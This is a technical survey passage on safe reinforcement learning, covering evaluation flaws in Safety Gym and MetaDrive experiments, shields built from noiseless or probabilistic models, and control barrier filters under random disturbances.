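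These numbers are invented, and a closed-loop policy may do better if it notices that it is slowing too gradually and can brake harder. A researcher could test this by lowering the friction in the simulator and rerunning the same policy. Ji and colleagues point to another benchmark, safe-control-gym, whose software can disturb a robot's inputs and state and change its inertial properties, such as its mass. They acknowledge that results from their own simulated tasks may not transfer well to complex real applications and leave tests on physical robots to future work.

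One defence of Safety Gym is that Ray and colleagues intended the simulator to stand in for the real world, not mainly to rehearse deployment. They expected that accurate simulators would be too hard to build for some problems and that agents would have to learn in the real world, so they recommend counting every violation during training. Fixed physics matters less for that purpose, because a robot that learns on its own hardware experiences its real friction and sensor noise from the start. It matters more when researchers use the final cost in Safety Gym as evidence that a finished policy is safe elsewhere.

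Yang and his co-authors prove that a policy that is safe in a training environment is also safe in a target environment, provided that the target's budget is no stricter and the translation between the two preserves the expected future cost of every action. Their experiments met this condition by using Safety Gym for both environments. A real floor with less grip than the simulated one would violate it, so the proof would not apply to the robot.

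## A safety gain measured twice in the MetaDrive driving simulator

A test with plenty of randomness can still mislead if researchers don't control that randomness or don't keep the test separate from training. In 2026 two researchers tested the same safety method twice in MetaDrive, the driving simulator that generates its own roads, and got different results. In June, *Seeing Before Colliding* reported a large safety gain in medium traffic and almost none in heavy traffic. In September, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reported no gain in medium traffic, a large gain in heavy traffic and a large loss in light traffic.

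### The method and its two sets of results

The method adds a vision-language model to PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm that adjusts the price of violations to keep the average cost within a budget. The model is CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a description. It is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it. While the car learns to drive, CLIP compares pictures of the scene with four reassuring descriptions and four alarming ones, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". The two average scores, u⁺ and u⁻, enter training in different places:

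$$\tilde r = r + 0.1\,\kappa\,u^{+}, \qquad g = (\hat J_c - d) + 0.01\,(\bar u^{-} - 0.5).$$

The first formula adds a bonus to the car's reward r. The gate κ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the bonus when CLIP's two scores are close. In the second formula, Ĵ_c is the average cost per episode, d is the cost limit of 25, and ū⁻ is the average alarm score. A positive g raises the penalty for violations. The alarm score was meant to rise before a crash and so make the algorithm cautious earlier. The driving policy never receives the pictures or the scores.

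Tetteh and Fleming used three settings, with traffic and road length increasing from Easy to Hard. They called an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the budget. The table shows the percentage of episodes that were catastrophes, with the September change in percentage points and its 95% interval in the last column.

| Setting | June, PPO-Lagrangian | June, with CLIP | September, PPO-Lagrangian | September, with CLIP | September change |
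|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |

Both rounds used three training seeds per method on Easy and five on Medium. On Hard, the June round used five and the September round used ten. Each trained policy drove 20 test episodes in June and 50 in September.

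On Medium, the catastrophe rate with CLIP hardly changed between June and September. The gain disappeared because the rate for plain PPO-Lagrangian fell by 15 percentage points, as much as the whole effect reported in June. Results for individual runs changed much more. The baseline policy with training seed 789 had catastrophes in 60% of its episodes in June, while its September counterpart had them in 6%.

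The June paper's 95% interval for Medium, −26 to −5 points, was too narrow because Tetteh and Fleming resampled the 100 test episodes per method as if they were independent. The episodes came from only five policies per method, and a badly trained policy crashes in many of its 20 episodes. If the five policies are treated as the sample instead, the per-seed rates in the June paper give a standard error of about 10 points, and the interval includes zero. The September intervals come from resampling training seeds, which is better when the claim is about a training method.

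### How a test seed wraps round into the training pool

*Seeing Before Colliding* called its test episodes held-out and described a fix for a "seed leak" that had mixed training and test scenarios. The fix failed for a simple arithmetic reason.

MetaDrive numbers its scenarios. According to MetaDrive's *Configuration* page, a user defines a pool by giving the first number and the number of scenarios, for example 200 maps starting at 0. A seed outside the pool is not valid, so software built on top of MetaDrive has to convert it. The source code of ALF, a reinforcement-learning library, does this by taking a remainder:

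$$\text{scenario} = s_0 + (\text{seed} \bmod n),$$

where s₀ is the first scenario in the pool and n is the size of the pool. Tetteh and Fleming's harness, the software that sets up each test and scores it, also took the remainder, with a pool that started at 0. Their evaluation seeds began at 10000, which looks safely distant from anything used in training.

| Evaluation seed | Pool of 100 from 0 | Pool of 10,000 from 0 | Separate pool of 50 from 10,000 |
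|---|---|---|---|
| 10000 | 0 | 0 | 10000 |
| 10019 | 19 | 19 | 10019 |
| 10049 | 49 | 49 | 10049 |

In June, Tetteh and Fleming noticed that, with the default pool of 100 scenarios, their test seeds selected scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training set. They enlarged the pool to 10,000 and assumed the test scenarios were now new. But dividing 10,000 by 10,000 also leaves no remainder, so the seeds still selected scenarios 0 to 19. A separate test pool, as in the last column, would have solved the problem. The examples in MetaDrive's *RL Environments* documentation use separate training and test environments.

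Before the change, both methods had catastrophe rates of about 40%. Afterwards a gap appeared between them on Medium, and the June paper presented it as the expected safety gain, now visible because the leak was gone. That explanation can't be right if the test scenarios had the same numbers before and after. For the fall from 41% to 26%, the June paper reports a pool of 10,000 scenarios and the September paper reports a pool of 100, but both pools lead to the same twenty scenarios.

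The larger pool made it less likely that the car had driven a given test scenario during training. Training lasted a million steps and an episode at most 1,000, so there were at least 1,000 training episodes. If each of 1,000 episodes drew its scenario at random, the chance that a particular scenario came up is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.9%, with a pool of 100. With a pool of 10,000, it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, and somewhat more if many episodes ended early.

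Most of the September test scenarios may therefore have been new to the car. Nobody can check, because Tetteh and Fleming did not record which scenarios each training run used. They now describe the results as performance on the training distribution and make no claim about unseen roads. The overlap also seems a weak explanation for the change in results, since it would normally make both methods look better.

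### Traffic and start positions that ignored the seed

The evaluation seed fixed the road but not the traffic. MetaDrive could draw new traffic at every reset, regardless of the scenario number, so two methods tested with the same twenty seeds drove on the same roads among different cars. In June, the harness also kept one simulator running through a series of episodes. The simulator retained some state between episodes, so the outcome of one episode could depend on earlier ones.

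For the September tests, Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for each episode. When they repeated five episodes, the rewards, costs and lengths were identical. They left the traffic random during training to keep it varied. With fixed test traffic, both methods face the same cars, but each road is tested with only one traffic pattern.

Bullet Safety-Gym, another simulator used in both papers, has a different fault. Its car has to reach a goal among eight puddles and a moving box, but requesting the same seed does not reproduce the same start. Each episode has a new random start, so researchers can't match episodes between methods. This doesn't favour either method, but researchers need more episodes to detect a difference.

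In June, with 120 episodes per method, the catastrophe rates on Bullet were 7.5% without CLIP (nine catastrophes) and 5.0% with it (six). *Seeing Before Colliding* reported that the difference was not statistically detectable but described it as consistent with a benefit. In September, with 1,200 episodes per method, the rates were 13.2% without CLIP and 12.7% with it, and the interval for the difference ran from −3.1 to +1.9 points.

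### The same training twice

Better control of the test can't remove variation that comes from training. Tetteh and Fleming measured this variation by accident. They had trained a second set of policies to test a recalibrated gate, then found that the recalibration had never taken effect in MetaDrive. The second set therefore independently repeated the first with the same settings, using five training seeds for each level of difficulty.

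| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP, first set | With CLIP, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | 25.2% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | 27.6% |

The two sets differ by 7.5 points on Easy, 6.8 on Medium and 8.2 on Hard. On the four Hard training seeds they share, the difference is 11.5 points, almost as large as the method's reported gain of 12.2. With the second set, the gain on Hard would have been 4 points, and the small loss on Medium would have been a gain of about 5. The result on Easy gets worse with either set.

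The result on Hard still has some support. Its interval excludes zero with ten training seeds per method, and nine of the ten CLIP policies had a lower catastrophe rate than the baseline policy with the same training seed. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that they can detect the direction of the effect but not its size. The evidence for the direction would be more convincing if they had also repeated the baseline.

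None of this explains why the June and September results differ. Between the two rounds, the researchers trained new policies, raised the number of test episodes from 20 to 50, fixed the traffic, stopped reusing the simulator and added training seeds on Hard. The pool may also have changed. Any of these changes, or chance, could have moved the rates. Running the June policies through the September harness would separate the effect of the new test from that of retraining, but neither paper reports that comparison.

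Some other differences may be only in how the papers describe the experiments. The June paper gives networks with 256 units per layer and the September paper 64, yet many results for individual training runs on a racing task are the same in both. At least for that task, the September paper may be correcting the June paper's description of the same experiments.

Tetteh and Fleming deserve credit for publishing the correction. They plotted the old and new rates side by side, reported the loss on Easy prominently, and withdrew the claim that CLIP warns of collisions. In June, they had offered plausible explanations for a pattern that did not last. They had attributed the gain on Medium to merging cars that were visible several steps before impact, the lack of a gain on Easy to sparse traffic, and the lack of one on Hard partly to blocked views.

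The September paper tested the warning idea directly on the racing task. None of CLIP's scores rose in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision. The alarm score hardly varied, with a mean of 0.626 and a standard deviation of 0.0065. Its term in g was therefore about 0.001, whereas the cost term had a median size of 15. Removing the CLIP term from the recorded updates changed the penalty for violations by less than 0.0004 in every run. The researchers did not measure warning times in MetaDrive, but the term was just as negligible there, so it can't explain the gain on Hard. The main remaining difference between the methods is the bonus.

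### Safety scores earned by standing still

A car that stays still rarely hits anything, so passive driving may explain part of the gain, as Tetteh and Fleming accept. On Hard, 28.6% of the episodes with CLIP had no cost and a reward below 20, compared with 5.2% for plain PPO-Lagrangian. Most of these episodes came from two of the ten training seeds.

By a rough calculation, inactivity could account for about half the gain. Each method drove 500 episodes on Hard. Excluding the passive episodes, the CLIP policies had 97 catastrophes in 357 episodes (27%) and the baseline had 158 in 474 (33%), so the gap falls from 12 percentage points to 6. This isn't a clean comparison, because some of the excluded episodes might have gone well if the car had driven on.

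Checking the reward as well as the cost might not expose the problem. This version of MetaDrive penalizes crashes so heavily that the average reward on Hard was −653 for the baseline and −468 with CLIP. A car that does nothing gets a reward near zero, so it improves both averages. Distance travelled or the share of routes completed would be a better check.

The racing task, FormulaOne from Safety-Gymnasium, is a clearer case. A car must pass seven stages of a walled track with 200 barriers. *Seeing Before Colliding* presented the CLIP method as the only one that stayed within budget on most training seeds and still earned a substantial reward, about 32 per episode. The other methods that stayed within budget had rewards near zero, and the paper dismissed their low costs as the result of the car not moving.

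But the 32 points included CLIP's bonus. With a reassuring score of about 0.63 per step and a weight of 0.1, a car can collect about 63 bonus points in a 1,000-step episode, wherever it is on the track, before the gate reduces them. In September, Tetteh and Fleming tested the same kind of policy without the bonus, and its average reward was 0.06. They also measured progress for six methods, including this one, and no car completed a stage in 1,000 episodes.

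No car reached the end of the first stage of this track, and lower cost mostly reflected less driving. Average cost and distance travelled had a correlation of 0.98 across the six methods, although two methods that drove much further than the rest account for most of it. The CLIP method's average cost of 22 was 80% lower than that of a PPO-Lagrangian baseline with different training settings (109), but twice that of one with closely matched settings and only two training seeds (11).

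## Shields computed from a model without noise

Constrained reinforcement learning doesn't prevent an agent from breaking a safety rule, and researchers count how often it does. A shield instead checks each action before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation. It needs a model of the environment to predict what an action could lead to. The shield can guarantee safety even in a noisy environment if the model includes every outcome that can really happen. But if the model gives each action a single outcome, the guarantee holds only when actions always have that outcome, and a test in an equally noiseless simulator can't reveal the problem.

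### From a safety rule to a blocked action

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues set out the standard way to construct a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank, where an agent opens and closes the inlet valve and learns to save energy. They build the shield in four steps.

1. The designer writes a safety specification in a formal logic. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its new position for at least three seconds. Software turns this into an automaton, a state machine that enters an error state as soon as something breaks the rule.
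2. The designer writes an abstraction, a coarse description of what the environment can do. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities.
3. Software combines the two into a game. The environment chooses any observation l that the abstraction allows, and the system answers with an action a. An algorithm then finds the winning region W, the largest set of safe states that the system never has to leave:

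$$W = \{\, g \in F : \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\},$$

where F is the set of safe states and δ gives the next state of the game.

4. In state g, after observation l, the shield allows only actions for which δ(g, l, a) is in W. It can give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, or let the agent choose freely and replace a forbidden choice.

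For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres could flow in. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, since 3 litres could drain during three seconds with the valve closed.

In the game, the environment is an opponent, so the likelihood of each outcome doesn't matter. The inflow can vary between 1 and 2 litres per second in any pattern, including at random, and the tank still won't overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a violation can occur only after the environment has done something the abstraction rules out. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, taking it would carry a risk of violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

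The guarantee therefore depends on the abstraction being complete. If a pressure surge pushed 3 litres per second through the valve and an agent opened it at 93 litres, the tank would have to hold 102 litres three seconds later. The construction also counts any contradiction of the abstraction as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. In the tank example, all such cases lead to one "paradise state" from which the system can't lose. Taken literally, this means the shield blocks nothing after the first contradiction, unless an engineer adds a way to reset it.

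The experiments covered two gridworlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the tank. The shielded agents kept to their safety rules and learned at least as well as the unshielded ones. However, the researchers used exact abstractions for the gridworlds, and the car moved exactly 3 pixels per step. These tests confirm the proof but don't measure what happens when an abstraction leaves something out.

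### Learning a deterministic model from experience

Designers often lack the knowledge to write an abstraction by hand. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns the model while the agent trains. The algorithm stores every sequence of actions and outcomes in a tree, then merges branches that have behaved alike for long enough to form a state machine. It regularly computes a new shield from this state machine. It treats actions that the agent hasn't tried as safe, since otherwise the agent could never explore.

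Waga and colleagues state in their conclusion that the method assumes a deterministic system once the actions of both the agent and the environment are fixed. The tank's inflow can still be random, because the shield observes it and records it as an action by the environment. But if a robot's wheel slips and the shield doesn't record the slip separately, the same sequence of recorded actions can end safely one time and in a fall the next, and no deterministic machine can reproduce both outcomes. Treating untried actions as safe adds to the problem. An action that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of showing no failure in its first ten trials.

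Waga and his co-authors adapted seven benchmarks to dynamic shielding by removing all randomness that the shield could not observe, so their results don't show how the method copes with such randomness. Dynamic shielding reduced the number of training episodes with unwanted behaviour in every benchmark. The reduction was about 77% in a car-racing game, but in a gridworld with a second robot that moved at random, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The final controllers in that gridworld were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without a shield. The researchers suggest that the shield had generalised too broadly from past failures and blocked useful exploration.

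### Checking for a way back to safety

Model predictive shielding doesn't work out all the safe states in advance. It relies on a backup controller, such as one that brakes a car to a halt, and asks at each step whether that controller could still rescue the system:

1. The shield predicts the state that the learned policy's next action would lead to.
2. It simulates the backup controller from that state and checks that the system comes to rest without a violation.
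3. If it does, the learned policy acts. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

When the dynamics are deterministic, one simulation answers the question in the second step. With noise, every simulation turns out differently. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, adapted the method to systems of the form

$$x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k),$$

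where x is the state, u the control input and w a random disturbance with a known distribution. Their shield plans a reference path x̄ to a resting point as if there were no noise. It then simulates N noisy runs in which the backup controller tries to follow the path, and for each time step t it fits a box B(t) around the deviations. The learned policy may act only if

$$\bar x(t) + B(t) \subseteq X_{\text{safe}} \;\text{ for } t = 0, \dots, T, \qquad \bar x(T) + B(T) \subseteq G,$$

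where X_safe is the set of safe states and G is a region around the resting point in which a simple controller can hold the system steady. The path must therefore be safe with room to spare on all sides.

Li and Bastani tested shields on a cart balancing a pole and on two kinds of moving particle among obstacles, with small uniform disturbances to the velocities. The learned policy alone was frequently unsafe. The older, non-robust shield was only slightly safer, even though its backup controller could have kept the system safe without disturbances. The robust shield had a measured safety probability of 1.0 in all three environments. In the hardest one, it lowered the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%.

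The evidence for that safety comes from the experiments more than from the theory. For a state with n dimensions, the paper requires

$$N \ge \frac{n \log(2eN/n) + \log(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

simulated runs to ensure that a new run leaves a given box with probability at most ε, where δ is the chance that the sample itself was misleading. The researchers used 1,500 runs and four dimensions. With δ at 1%, this gives an ε of about 16% for every time step, and the bounds for seven steps already add up to more than 100%. They also reused boxes computed from one starting state to save time, and they acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee. They ran 50 scenarios with three random seeds. If that makes 150 runs per environment, a record without failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2%.

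### Two routes past a hazard

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes to its goal and can't turn back once it has chosen. The first route has six cells beside a hazard, and the second has two. In each of these cells the robot has a 5% chance of slipping into the hazard, independently of the others. The risks are

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%.$$

| Shield | Route with six hazard cells | Route with two hazard cells |
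|---|---|---|
| Model without slips | Allowed, rated 0% | Allowed, rated 0% |
| Model with slips, no risk accepted | Blocked | Blocked |
| Model with slips and their probability, 10% limit | Blocked | Allowed |

The shield computed from the noiseless model won't stop the robot from taking the riskier route. Adding slips to the abstraction makes the classical shield safe but leaves the robot with no way to reach its goal. A shield can distinguish the two routes only if it is given the probability of a slip and the level of risk the designer accepts.

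The slip rate in the model has to be accurate when a route's risk is close to the limit. The second route's risk stays below 10% only if the slip rate is at most 5.13%. If the true rate is 6%, the route's risk is 11.6%. But a designer who estimates the rate from 100 trial steps has a 44% chance of seeing five slips or fewer, and a shield computed from that frequency would allow the route.

### Risk already taken

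Under a limit on probability, risk can accumulate over successive actions, a problem that classical shields don't have. Many probabilistic shields judge each action by the risk from the current state onwards and ignore the risk the agent has already taken. If the robot met five stretches like the second route, with a safe stopping place after each, such a shield would allow every stretch because each carries a risk of 9.75%, but the total risk would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

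*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar fault in the widely used δ-shields, which don't guarantee any overall level of safety. These shields block an action if it is riskier than the safest available action by more than a set factor. The paper also proves that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and allow every safe policy.

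An example with two rooms shows how the proof works. A robot enters one of the rooms with equal probability, and each room has a safe door and a fatal door. The robot's probability of dying must not exceed 50%. A robot that uses the fatal door in only one of the rooms is within this limit, whichever room it is, but a robot that uses it in both always dies. A shield only observes what the robot does in the room it has reached, so it can't determine whether the robot would also have used the fatal door in the other room. To enforce the limit, it has to block the fatal door in at least one room, which interferes with a policy that was already within the limit.

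Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by making the agent commit itself in advance. The agent has a risk budget y and must divide it among the states that could come next. The shield allows action a only if

$$\max_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \le y,$$

where v(s′) is the budget assigned to the next state s′, a violation counts as 1, and the maximum is over all transition probabilities compatible with the data. Agents that choose at random must meet the condition on average. In the example of the rooms, a robot with a budget of 50% can assign 100% to the first room and nothing to the second. The shield then knows which fatal door to block.

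On the route with two hazard cells, the robot starts with a budget of 10%. The first cell uses 5%, which leaves (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95 = 5.26% if the robot doesn't slip. After the second cell, it has 0.28% left, so the shield would block a third such cell even if the robot hadn't slipped so far.

### Shields for unknown probabilities

Recent shields differ in how much the designer must know about the environment. Heck and colleagues start from a complete model with exact probabilities. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimates the probabilities from samples of every action in every state, which in practice requires a simulator that can start in any state. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses a fixed set of past records, for cases where trying out actions would be too dangerous. *Adaptive Probabilistic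 Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) updates the estimates and the shield while the agent trains. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the model with a neural network, the cost critic, trained to estimate the lowest future cost after each action.

| Source | What the designer must know | Data | Guarantee |
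|---|---|---|---|
| Heck and colleagues | The full model, with probabilities | Optional logs of past actions | Total risk within the limit, for the strongest versions |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, robust shield | Which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability any of them can have | 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action | Total risk within the limit, with a chosen confidence |
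| Galesloot and colleagues | Which transitions are possible; which states are unsafe | A fixed dataset | Future risk within the limit is achievable after each allowed action, with high confidence |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Which transitions are possible; which states are unsafe | The agent's own training episodes | None for total risk |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, *PROSH* | No model | The agent's own training episodes | Expected cost within the budget, plus an allowance for the critic's error |

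The robust methods replace each estimated probability with an interval and plan for the worst values inside it. With N samples of an action, Galesloot and colleagues use a margin of

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

on each side, where δ is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside. Suppose the robot has slipped in 5% of 1,000 trial steps. With δ at 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the slip rate could be as high as 9.3% and the shorter hazard stretch could have a risk of 17.7%. A robust shield with a 10% limit blocks it. To get the upper end of the interval below 5.13%, the designer would need about a million trial steps. The Clopper–Pearson intervals used by Hamel-De le Court and his co-authors are tighter for rare events and would need roughly 100,000. With a limit of 15%, about 2,300 steps would be enough even under the first formula.

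These intervals account for limited data but not for the simulator's lack of noise. If the designer's list of possible transitions leaves out slips, their probability is fixed at zero. If the list includes them but 20,000 simulated steps contain none, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval puts the slip rate below 0.02%. A robust shield would then estimate the risk of even the route with six hazard cells at about 0.1%. More data from the same simulator would narrow the interval around the wrong slip rate.

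In experiments with three simulated tasks, a shield based on simple frequency estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shield met that level whenever there was enough data to construct it, but it earned less reward when samples were few. With more samples, its reward approached that of a shield built from the true probabilities. The measured safety levels are rough because each comes from three training seeds with 15 test episodes per seed, so the proof is better evidence than the measurements.

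Galesloot and colleagues report that, on four benchmarks, adding the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and raised both average and worst-case performance, particularly when there was little data. Perhaps the shield kept the agent away from actions whose apparent rewards were based on only a few records.

### A shield without a model

*PROSH* also gives the agent a risk budget, but checks it against the cost critic. When a planned mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest. For a starting budget x₀, the expected discounted cost C satisfies

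$$C \le x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

provided that x₀ is large enough for the safest action, where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor for costs. This bound also holds in stochastic environments, but it can be loose. With γ at 0.99, an error of just 0.1 adds 20 to the bound, twice the budget of 10 that the paper uses in most of its tests.

The method's second claim is that restricting the agent to shielded policies doesn't rule out the best safe policy. The paper proves this only for deterministic environments, and states that restriction openly. In a stochastic environment, the shield may therefore reduce the agent's reward without improving safety.

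The researchers tested *PROSH* on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each. Its average cost stayed within the budget throughout training in the two velocity tasks, and after a short initial period in two tasks that involved driving around a circle. The two tasks with random goals and hazards were harder. On one, the researchers classed every method as unsafe except a very cautious one that earned almost no reward. *PROSH* came closer to the limit than the remaining methods but earned less reward than the constrained method CPO.

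### Is perfect safety the wrong standard?

One objection is that no shield can guarantee zero violations in a noisy world, so a noiseless model shouldn't be faulted for failing to do so. The premise is correct when the noise has no upper limit. If a gust of wind can have any strength, every action carries some chance of disaster, and a classical shield whose abstraction includes every possible gust finds no winning region. Li and Bastani accept this and don't claim safety over an unlimited time. Even a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step adds up to 1% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 100,000.

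But a designer can still set a risk limit over a period of time and test whether the shield keeps to it. A shield computed without noise can't enforce such a limit, because it rates a 10% risk and a 27% risk both as zero. Many disturbances are also bounded. The noise in Li and Bastani's experiments never exceeded 0.01 in either direction, and a shield can prepare for the worst value of bounded noise, as it does for the water tank's inflow. Engineers do much the same with safety filters for continuous control.

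The stronger objection is that a classical shield can be too cautious. Heck and colleagues note that it may block most actions, because it rejects any action with even a tiny chance of harm. One of their designs, which assumes the worst about what the agent would have done elsewhere, allows the same actions as a classical shield.

Brorholt and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses as its shield looks further ahead. In their Crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip, then follows its choice for 100 steps. In Gravity, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. The shield had a 5% risk limit, and the table gives averages over 100 repetitions. A model checker calculated the share of unsafe episodes from the true probabilities, so that share doesn't depend on chance in the test episodes.

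| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Crossroads, reward | Gravity, unsafe episodes | Gravity, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In Crossroads, a shield with a 75-step lookahead was no better than one with a six-step lookahead. If the risk were spread evenly along the road, it would have exceeded 5% within 12 steps, so most of the danger probably comes near the end. A shield can have a correct model of the noise and still rate a dangerous road as safe if its lookahead is too short.

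In Gravity, the agent without a shield had unsafe outcomes in 99.2% of episodes and earned a reward of 30.35. With a shield that used the true probabilities, it had unsafe outcomes in 4.5% of episodes and earned 19.86. With the learned shield and a 100-step lookahead, the agent was similarly safe but earned less than half as much, so most of the additional loss in reward came from not knowing the probabilities.

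A cautious shield isn't always safe either. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. The shield often found no action that met the limit, so it allowed the ones it rated least risky. Its pessimistic risk estimates for unfamiliar states also kept the agent on a familiar but mediocre route when a safer one may have been available.

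## Control barrier filters when disturbances are random

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so a shield that works from a finite list of states often doesn't suit it. Control engineers more often use a safety filter, and many filters rely on a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far each state is from danger. If the filter has an exact model and nothing disturbs the robot, a short proof shows that the robot stays safe forever. Random disturbances invalidate the proof, so the designer has to add a margin or settle for a probability of staying safe.

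### From a barrier function to a filter

A barrier function h assigns a number to every state x, and the state is safe if h(x) is at least 0. For a slow cart approaching a wall, h can simply be the distance to the wall. For systems that act in discrete steps, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use a condition equivalent to

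$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-a)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < a \le 1.$$

The constant a is the largest share of the remaining distance that the cart may cover in one step. With a = 0.2, a cart 10 metres from the wall must still be at least 8 metres away after one step and 6.4 metres away after two. With a = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be safe.

The filter takes the action u that the learned policy proposes and looks for the nearest action v that meets the condition:

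$$\min_v \lVert v - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(F(x,v)) \ge (1-a)\,h(x),$$

where F is the model that predicts the next state. If the cart is 2 metres from the wall and the policy proposes to move 1 metre forward, the filter shortens the move to 0.4 metres. It leaves a proposal of 0.3 metres unchanged. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe the same nearest-action rule with other ways of defining the safe actions, such as a set of states that some controller can always keep the system inside.

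Safety follows by induction. If the condition holds at every step, then

$$h(x_k) \ge (1-a)^k\, h(x_0) \ge 0,$$

so a cart that starts on the safe side can get ever closer to the wall but never reaches it.

The proof requires that some action meet the condition in every safe state, which is why h for a heavy cart has to include its braking distance. It also requires that the model F be right. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods with hard guarantees, relaxes this second premise slightly. The model can be simpler than the real system, but it has to include everything the real system might do that matters for safety.

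### What noise does at the boundary

Now suppose a random disturbance d moves the system after each action, so the next state is F(x, v) + d. A policy that earns reward for being near the wall keeps pushing towards it, and the filter lets the planned distance shrink towards zero. In a test without noise, the cart ends up almost touching the wall and the violation count stays at zero. With symmetric noise, a cart whose planned position is exactly at the boundary ends up on the wrong side half the time.

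The filter corrects violations slowly, because when h is negative the condition only requires the next planned value to be a little less negative. A cart that always uses its full allowance follows h(next) = (1 − a)h(now) + d. In the long run h averages zero, so the cart spends about half its time in violation.

Keeping a margin helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and a controller returns the cart at each step to a planned margin of several standard deviations of the noise.

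| Margin, in standard deviations | Chance of crossing per step | Over 1,000 steps | Over 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 74% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 3.1% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.03% | 2.8% |

A robot that makes ten decisions per second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes and 100,000 in less than three hours. A margin of three standard deviations makes a violation unlikely at any single step, but the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps is 74%. The table understates the risk if large disturbances are more common than a Gaussian distribution implies, as they may be for a robot that sometimes trips.

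### A fixed margin for bounded disturbances

If the disturbance can never exceed some size D, the designer can restore the proof. Let L be the most that h can change when the state moves by one unit. The filter then requires

$$h(F(x,v)) \ge (1-a)\,h(x) + LD.$$

The disturbance can lower h by at most LD, so the actual next state still satisfies the original condition, and the induction works as before. For the cart, L is 1, so if gusts move it by up to 10 centimetres, the filter allows only actions whose predicted next position is at least 10 centimetres from the wall.

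This repair requires the cart to stay far enough back for the worst gust, even if that gust comes once a year. The motors must also be strong enough to move a cart at the boundary 10 centimetres away from it in one step. If they can't, the filter has no solution, and the designer has to choose a smaller safe set or stronger motors.

### A probability bound for unbounded disturbances

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no fixed margin covers all of it, and a filter, like a shield, can't guarantee safety indefinitely. Both Cosner and colleagues and *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) therefore put an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps, K.

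The filter now has to meet the barrier condition on average, so the expected value of h at the next step must be at least (1 − a)h(x). If h never exceeds M, a bound follows in four steps.

1. For each step k up to K, define

$$W_k = \frac{M}{(1-a)^K} - \frac{h(x_k)}{(1-a)^k}.$$

Because h is at most M, W is never negative.

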